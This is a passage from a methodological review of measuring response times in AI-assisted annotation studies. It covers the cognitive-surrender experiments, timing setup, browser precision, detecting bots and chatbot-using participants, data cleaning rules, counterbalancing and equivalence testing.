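These figures overstate how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to one that was set to give wrong answers got 31.5% right, 14.3 percentage points fewer. They consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If access made no difference when they didn't consult it, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did, which is still a large effect but much smaller than 79.8%.

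The time limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often. It seemed to make them follow right answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3% without the limit), perhaps because some ran out of time after opening the chatbot. Time pressure also made people worse at correcting the AI. Across Shaw and Nave's combined experiments, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than people without time pressure.

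In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often as the other participants did. Since they got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The feedback may have helped mainly by revealing that the chatbot made mistakes.

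Shaw and Nave list response times among the outcomes in their methods, but the main text reports no response-time results. They infer surrender from the answers alone, so someone who copied a wrong answer in three seconds counts the same as someone who spent a minute on the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw says that surrender can improve the speed of reasoning as well as its accuracy, but the paper's main text includes only the accuracy results.

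### What to record besides time

Each of these designs rules out some explanations for a fast or slow response and leaves others open.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a timer | That the timed group was simply more inclined to follow the AI | Whether people who are quick by choice rely more on it |
| A first answer without AI | That the person already agreed with the AI | Whether the person would have changed the answer anyway |
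| A clock that starts after the explanation appears | That waiting for the text made the response slow | Whether the person was reading, doubting or being persuaded |
| Wrong AI answers on randomly chosen items | That the AI was wrong only on hard items | Whether the person checked before following it |

Recording people's first answer, before they see the AI's advice, is especially useful because it shows whether they then keep or change it, as well as how long they take. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a version that interrupts people less, in which the AI's advice appears only if it contradicts their answer. People kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the advice was wrong, but only 41% of the time when they were wrong and the advice was right. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, which response times alone would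 not have shown.

Researchers also need enough trials with wrong advice to find out whether people check it. Slowing down on those trials suggests that people noticed a problem, but they may not have solved it. Swaroop and colleagues mention a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues in which people spent longer on items with wrong recommendations but were still less accurate on them than on items with correct ones.

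Asking people how hard they had to think measures effort more directly than response time does, although they may not judge it well. Reported effort and time were only weakly correlated in the companion study by Yu and colleagues, so neither can replace the other. Asking for a rating after every item would slow the work and might make people think more carefully than usual. Asking after a random sample of items would reduce both problems.

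*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they chose between two AI-generated images, a task like those developers use to collect preferences. The eye movements predicted people's choices with 68% accuracy and their confidence with 66%. People who were less confident looked back and forth between the images more often.

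When an annotator has an AI suggestion, the most useful thing to measure might be whether they looked at the item at all. Someone who accepts the suggested label without looking at the item can't have checked it, however long they took. Looking at the item doesn't prove that they checked the label, but a researcher could test whether people who look for longer reject more of the wrong suggestions. Eye tracking is still difficult to use outside a laboratory, although webcam-based methods are improving.

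## Recording and analysing response times

Few annotation projects have eye trackers, but nearly all can record when an item appeared and when the annotator answered. How researchers measure and clean these times can change the result. In *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Rockall, Li and colleagues (2023) timed experienced radiologists reading 188 body scans, with and without a map on which a model had marked suspicious areas. With the map, the mean reading time was 35 seconds shorter, but the median was 60 seconds longer.

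### When to start the clock

If the suggestion appears with the item, timing in every group should start when the item appears, as it did in the 2024 trial of prediction sets. The difference in response time between the groups then includes any time the suggestion adds or saves.

Starting the timer later can leave out some of the time that AI help adds. Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, timed two radiologists searching 100 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. With AI help, the radiologists had a second copy of each scan with possible aneurysms outlined in red. An observer started the stopwatch once all the images were open, so the recorded times left out opening the extra copy. Both radiologists were still slower with AI help.

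If the suggestion appears before the item, when to start timing depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose someone reads a suggestion for 1.5 seconds, then sees the item and answers in 3 seconds, while an unaided person takes 4 seconds. The aided person is 1 second faster if timing starts when the item appears, but half a second slower if it starts when the suggestion appears. A developer who pays for the annotator's time should use the longer interval. A psychologist who wants to know whether the suggestion speeds up the judgement itself might prefer the shorter one.

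If the suggestion appears after a first answer, researchers need four timestamps: when the item appeared, when the person first answered, when the suggestion appeared and when the person gave the final answer. The time between the last two is the time spent reconsidering, and the time between the first and last is the total time for the item.

The safest approach is to save the time of every event and calculate the intervals later. Browsers can also record when someone switches to another tab, which helps to explain a very long response time.

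### How accurate browsers are

*The timing mega-study* (Bridges, Pitiot and colleagues, 2020) tested five tools for running experiments online. A white square appeared on a screen, a robot pressed a button exactly 100 milliseconds later, and the researchers checked what response time the software recorded. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of tool, browser and operating system. Similar tests with more ordinary equipment include those in *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices* (Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues, 2020) and *Timing precision of the Individual Differences in Dutch Language Skills* (Monen, Shkaravska and colleagues, 2025).

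| Test | Equipment | Delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | Fast button box | 8–67 ms | 0.2–8 ms |
| Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues | Ordinary desktop and laptop keyboards | 71–87 ms | 8–28 ms |
| Monen and colleagues | Two laptops with simulated key presses | 81–136 ms | 8–27 ms |

Bridges's team develops PsychoPy, and Anwyl-Irvine's team develops Gorilla. Each team found that its own tool recorded response times most consistently, although the teams tested different versions of the tools.

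These errors are too small to matter for most annotation experiments. If response times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, adding 28 milliseconds of random error raises the standard deviation to 2.0002 seconds. A constant delay cancels out when researchers compare the same person's times with and without AI on the same computer. If they compare different people, random assignment spreads the slow computers across the groups.

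Constant delays matter when an analysis depends on absolute response times. In the X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, the estimates of non-decision time from the models were only 0.11 to 0.18 seconds. If participants' equipment added about 0.08 seconds, at most a tenth of a second remains for seeing the image, reading the advice and pressing a key. This makes it even more likely that the models' decision times include some of the reading.

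Browsers also affect how long an image stays on screen. Most screens refresh 60 times a second, so a photograph meant to appear for 0.22 seconds, as in the 2024 trial, will appear for 0.217 or 0.233 seconds at best. *An online browser-based attentional blink replication using visual objects* checked the timing on participants' own computers. For about three-quarters of them, images appeared within one screen refresh of the intended time. The rest had larger errors. In a task like the trial's, such errors would make the photographs easier for some people than for others.

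### Pay, feedback and awareness of being timed

The flat fee in the 2024 trial rewarded speed. At the average rate of £7.80 an hour, a 19-minute session paid about £2.47. An annotator who finished in 15 minutes would have earned about £9.90 an hour. The accuracy bonus gave annotators a reason to slow down. Cresswell and colleagues didn't vary either payment, so the trial can't show how much the payments affected speed. Annotators on an hourly wage might respond differently to the same suggestions, for example by spending the time they save on extra checks.

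Participants in the trial may also have sped up because feedback on the correct answers taught them how far to trust the suggestions. Annotators in a real project would not get this feedback, because nobody knows the correct answers yet. Researchers could look for such learning by comparing the suggestions' effect on early and late responses, or test for it properly by giving feedback to a random half of the participants.

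People may also work faster because they know someone is timing them. In Rockall and colleagues' study, radiologists dictated their findings to an assistant who recorded the time, and they finished sooner than the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that one reason was that the radiologists knew they were being timed. Di Noto and colleagues told their radiologists to work at the pace of a routine day, which may reduce this effect but probably can't remove it.

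### Bots and borrowed answers

Some participants in online studies ask a language model for answers, and some apparent participants may be software. Either can ruin a comparison between aided and unaided people. A control participant who consults a chatbot is no longer unaided, which makes the researchers' suggestions look less effective than they are.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which asking crowdworkers not to use language models reduced their use but didn't end it. Obstacles to copying, such as showing the instructions as an image, didn't end it either.

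Very fast answers can expose careless automation. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini completed a survey in 68 seconds that had taken people an average of 20 minutes. The model's times on individual questions did not indicate how hard the questions were, because the times depended on factors such as hardware. But software can easily wait before answering, and a person who pastes each item into a chatbot may take longer than an honest annotator, so a minimum response time would catch neither.

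Typing speed has similar limits. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a check that flagged answers written at more than 4.3 characters per second, including the time spent reading the question. Some of the flagged participants had clearly submitted AI-written text, but many had given short, quick answers. The threshold is roughly the average human typing speed, so it was bound to catch some fast typists.

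*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) uses average response times as evidence that participants were human. Participants took 27.6 seconds to respond in complex dialogues and 15.0 in simple ones, whereas people using a language model should have taken about equally long in both. The 12.6-second gap makes widespread cheating less likely but doesn't rule out cheating by a minority. The average gap would also be 12.6 seconds if one participant in ten used a model and took no longer in complex dialogues, while the rest took 14 seconds longer.

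Detailed records of behaviour seem more promising. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared people with seven AI agents that can operate a web browser, and differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably separated the two groups. A labelling task that needs only one key press per item produces much less of this data, though, and the method can't detect a person who reads the answer off a phone. Agents are also changing quickly. *CogArena* (2026) measures how well they can reproduce human behaviour in online experiments, including key presses under time pressure, and is intended to track the threat continuously.

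Researchers could also check whether a participant slows down on the items that slow other people down. But with 50 items, a genuine participant whose true correlation with the group is 0.3 could easily have a measured correlation anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A low correlation is therefore a reason to look more closely at a participant's answers, but not enough to exclude that participant.

### Cleaning the times

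Even honest participants produce some very long response times, because they stop to answer the door or go to bed. In the conversation-scoring data that Burleigh analysed, the median time was 4.1 seconds and the longest was over 24 hours.

Suppose an annotator takes 4, 5, 6, 5 and 60 seconds over five items. The typical time depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 16 s |
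| Mean after dropping times more than 2 standard deviations from it | 16 s |
| Geometric mean | 8.2 s |
| Median | 5 s |

An analyst calculates the geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to a time. It gives the 60-second response less weight than the arithmetic mean does, but more than the median does.

Van Maanen and colleagues dropped any trial more than 2 standard deviations from that person's mean. In this example, the rule drops nothing, because the 60-second response raises the standard deviation to 24.6 seconds and the upper limit to 65. The rule can never drop a value from a set of five, because none can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. It works better with hundreds of trials per person, as in the X-ray experiments, but an extreme value can still raise the limit enough that smaller outliers are kept. If one of 100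 responses takes 24 hours and the others take 5 seconds, the limit is about five hours, so the rule would not exclude a response that included a one-hour break.

The rule also tends to drop slow answers rather than fast ones, because response times usually have a long tail of slow answers. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the median time is 5 seconds, the rule drops every answer over 11.7 seconds, or about 4.5% of them. It drops no fast answers, because the lower limit is below zero. It would therefore keep an accidental key press after a tenth of a second and drop some careful answers to hard items.

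Burleigh capped times at each rater's 95th percentile instead of dropping them, so a slow decision still counted as slow. If one of three raters took a long break during an item and the other two had ordinary times, the median would still be an ordinary time. This method suits a comparison of items, but it would not work in a trial with separate aided and unaided groups. Burleigh expressed times relative to each person's own average, which gives everyone an average of zero and erases the difference between the groups.

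No rule for handling long response times is right for every purpose. If a 60-second delay was a break, the median describes the work better. If the annotator was struggling with a confusing suggestion, the delay is part of the time the suggestion took up, and a developer who wants to know the total time should use the mean.

Analysts should choose their rules for cleaning and averaging response times before they see the results. In Rockall and colleagues' data, two readings took more than two hours. A single two-hour reading adds about 35 seconds to the mean of 188 readings, as much as the difference between the means with and without the model's map. An analyst who chose between mean and median afterwards could have reported that the map saved time or that it added time. Trying several rules also makes false positives more common. With five unrelated tests of an effect that doesn't exist,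 the chance of at least one "significant" result is 23%, compared with 5% for a single test. Different cleaning rules give related results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

An analyst who writes the rule down in advance can still try others, and readers can then see which analysis came first and whether the conclusion holds under another reasonable rule.

### Practice and counterbalancing

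Practice can affect reading times much more than AI help does. In a study by Rockall and colleagues, 18 experienced radiologists read each of their assigned scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the model's map and once without. Reading times fell by 32% between the first and second rounds, from 689 to 467 seconds. They were only 6% shorter with the map than without it, at 560 versus 595 seconds, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 10% slower to 23% faster.

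The researchers could separate the two effects because they counterbalanced the order. The radiologist had the map in the first round for about half of the scans and in the second round for the rest.

| Order | First round | Second round | Apparent effect of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map first | 715 s without | 453 s with | 262 s faster |
| With the map first | 663 s with | 481 s without | 182 s slower |

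If everyone had started without the map, it would have seemed to save more than four minutes per scan. If everyone had started with it, it would have seemed to waste three. When the map comes second, its benefit adds to the benefit of practice, and when it comes first, the two work against each other:

practice + map = 262

practice − map = 182

Adding the equations and halving the result gives 222 seconds for practice. Subtracting them and halving gives 40 seconds for the map, close to the 35 seconds from the simple averages.

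This calculation assumes that practice helps equally in both orders. That seems roughly true here, since times fell by about a third between rounds both with the map and without it. It would not be true if, say, starting with the map taught radiologists where to look later.

Rockall and colleagues also report that the map saved 286 seconds, or 11%, in the second round. The 286 seconds don't match their averages for that round, which were 481 seconds without the map and 453 with it, a difference of 28 seconds. This is probably because their regression compared two readings of the same scan. A second-round reading with the map was always paired with a first-round reading without it, so most of the 286 seconds would come from practice.

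A practice effect half as large as the one in the MRI study would be enough to produce the entire 13% saving in the FrameNet study, where annotators always did the unaided work first.

Practice can also affect response times within a session, so Gutiérrez and colleagues repeated their comparison of video-labelling times without each annotator's first four videos and found a similar pattern. Randomly assigning each person to a single condition avoids order effects, because both groups get the same amount of practice, but it requires more people.

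### Comparing the groups

Cresswell and colleagues compared the groups' average total times with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the average total times in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those totals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test doesn't require both groups to have the same spread, which is useful if suggestions speed up some people but not others.

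Using one total per person avoids the serious mistake of treating answers from the same person as independent. Fifty people who each label 50 items give 2,500 answers, but a slow person is slow on most items. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.3, the 2,500 answers are only as informative about the group's average as one answer each from 159 people. In their follow-up study of fairness, Cresswell and colleagues warn that analyses which ignore this correlation can make results look more certain than they are.

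Totals have drawbacks, though. One long break can dominate a person's total, and the test ignores the fact that some people happened to get harder items. A mixed-effects model uses every answer and estimates the differences between people and between items:

ln Tᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁·conditionᵢ + β₂·orderᵢⱼ + uᵢ + wⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the time person i took on item j. Condition is 1 if the person saw suggestions and 0 if not, and order is the item's position in the session. The person's general slowness is uᵢ, the item's time demand is wⱼ, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. This is the earlier lognormal model with added terms for suggestions and practice.

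The model treats the uᵢ as draws from one bell curve and the wⱼ as draws from another. If someone answered only a few items, the model pulls the estimate of that person's slowness towards the average, since a few slow answers could easily be chance.

The coefficient of interest is β₁, which describes a percentage change because the times are in logarithms. Gutiérrez and colleagues fitted a similar model, with video length as an extra term, and estimated β₁ at −0.263. Since e to the power −0.263 is 0.769, annotators took 23.1% less time with suggestions.

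The model assumes that suggestions changed everyone's response time by the same percentage, although five of the 18 annotators were not faster with them. A model could instead give each person a separate effect, drawn from a bell curve. Without these separate effects, the confidence interval tends to be too narrow.

The t-test on totals compares total time, while the log model compares geometric means, which are closer to the typical time. Suppose suggestions cut the typical response time by 10% but also cause more long deliberations, so that the standard deviation of the log times rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The log model would show a 10% saving, but the total time would rise by about 1.5%. An analyst who cares about cost should also report the difference in mean seconds.

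### When a difference is not significant

With 50 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations (d = 0.57). If people's average times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, that is 1.1 seconds per item. This is because the standard error of d is about √(2/50), or 0.2, and 80% power requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error.

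| True difference (d) | Chance of detecting it with 50 per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 394 |
| 0.4 | About 50% | 100 |
| 0.57 | 80% | 50 |

The trial's non-significant results therefore don't show that people were equally fast with and without suggestions. For the photographs, the estimated advantage of conformal sets was d = 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.8, so the sets may have made no difference or saved a lot of time.

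Collecting more answers from the same people would hardly help. Suppose people's general slowness has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log time, and a person's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 people per group, a study could reliably detect a time saving of about 20% whether each person labelled 50 items or 100, because the main source of uncertainty is which people ended up in which group. If the same 100 people each labelled 25 items with suggestions and 25 without, the study could detect a saving of about 7%, even if the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. The researchers would then need to counterbalance the order.

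To show that annotators work at practically the same speed with and without AI suggestions, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide how large a difference would matter, for example half a second per item. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a slowdown of half a second or more and the other to rule out a speedup of that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, researchers can treat the speeds as practically the same. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and +0.5 seconds.

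If the estimated difference is 0.1 seconds with a standard error of 0.2, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.43, and the researchers can claim equivalence. With a standard error of 0.4, it runs from −0.56 to 0.76. The researchers can then claim neither a difference nor equivalence, and should say that they don't know.

For the emotion task in the 2024 trial, the 90% interval for the difference in response time runs from roughly 0.1 standard deviations faster with conformal sets to 0.5 slower, compared with no sets. A claim of equivalence would need a margin of more than half a standard deviation, which is too wide to be useful. Even if the two groups were truly equally fast, a trial with 50 people per group would establish equivalence within 0.4 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 107 people per group.

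Researchers sometimes predict that two conditions will give equal results but then test for a difference. Di Noto and colleagues expected their senior radiologist to find as many aneurysms with AI as without it, and planned to check this with a test for differences. The radiologist found 87% both times, but there were only 47 aneurysms, and a test for differences can't confirm that the rates are equal, however similar they look.

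### Which answers to compare

Analysts often discard wrong answers before they compare response times, because mistakes may come from inattention. In a randomised trial, this can make response times appear to differ between groups when they don't. In the invented example below, suggestions improve accuracy on hard items but don't affect speed.

| | Control group | Group with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
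| 50 easy items | 4 s each, 50 correct | 4 s each, 50 correct |
| 50 hard items | 10 s each, 10 correct | 10 s each, 40 correct |
| Average of all answers | 7.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Average of correct answers | 5.0 s | 6.7 s |

Among correct answers, people who saw AI suggestions appear to be 1.7 seconds slower. They got more of the hard items right, so their average includes more slow answers. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but keeping only the correct answers left a different mix of items in each group.

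Keeping only adopted answers (those inside the suggested set) causes the same problem. Suggestions move some answers on hard items into the set, so the aided group again keeps more hard items than the control group. A cleaning rule can also bias the comparison. If people sometimes accept a suggestion in 0.8 seconds, dropping all answers under 1 second removes mostly aided answers and makes aided answers look slower than they were.

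Selecting items by a property fixed before the experiment does not bias the comparison. If the analyst in the example compares only the hard items, both groups average 10 seconds, which correctly shows no effect. The earlier comparison of singletons with larger sets was fair because set size is fixed in advance. Comment length would also work, as would difficulty ratings from people outside the trial.

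Estimating difficulty from the control group's own times would make the suggestions seem to save time on hard items even if they had no effect. Suppose every item really takes 5 seconds, but the control group's average for each item is too high or too low by chance. The items that look hardest might have a control average of 6 seconds. The aided group would still average 5 seconds on them, so the suggestions would seem to save a second.

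### What a study should report

A reader can't judge a claim about response times without at least the following:

- what each group saw, in what order, and which events started and stopped the clock
- the software and input device, any time limit, how participants earned their money and whether they learned the correct answers
- how the researchers assigned people to conditions, and the results for each round if people worked in more than one
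- how they looked for bots and language-model use, and how many people they excluded from each group
- the cleaning rules, whether they fixed them in advance, and how many answers each rule changed in each group
- the mean, median and standard deviation of the times in seconds, next to the accuracy of the same answers
- the estimated difference with its confidence interval, including when it is not significant
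- for any comparison of a subset, how they chose the subset and whether participants' behaviour could have affected it

Ideally, researchers would also publish the individual times, with a code for each person and item. Anyone who doubted a cleaning rule could then try another one.
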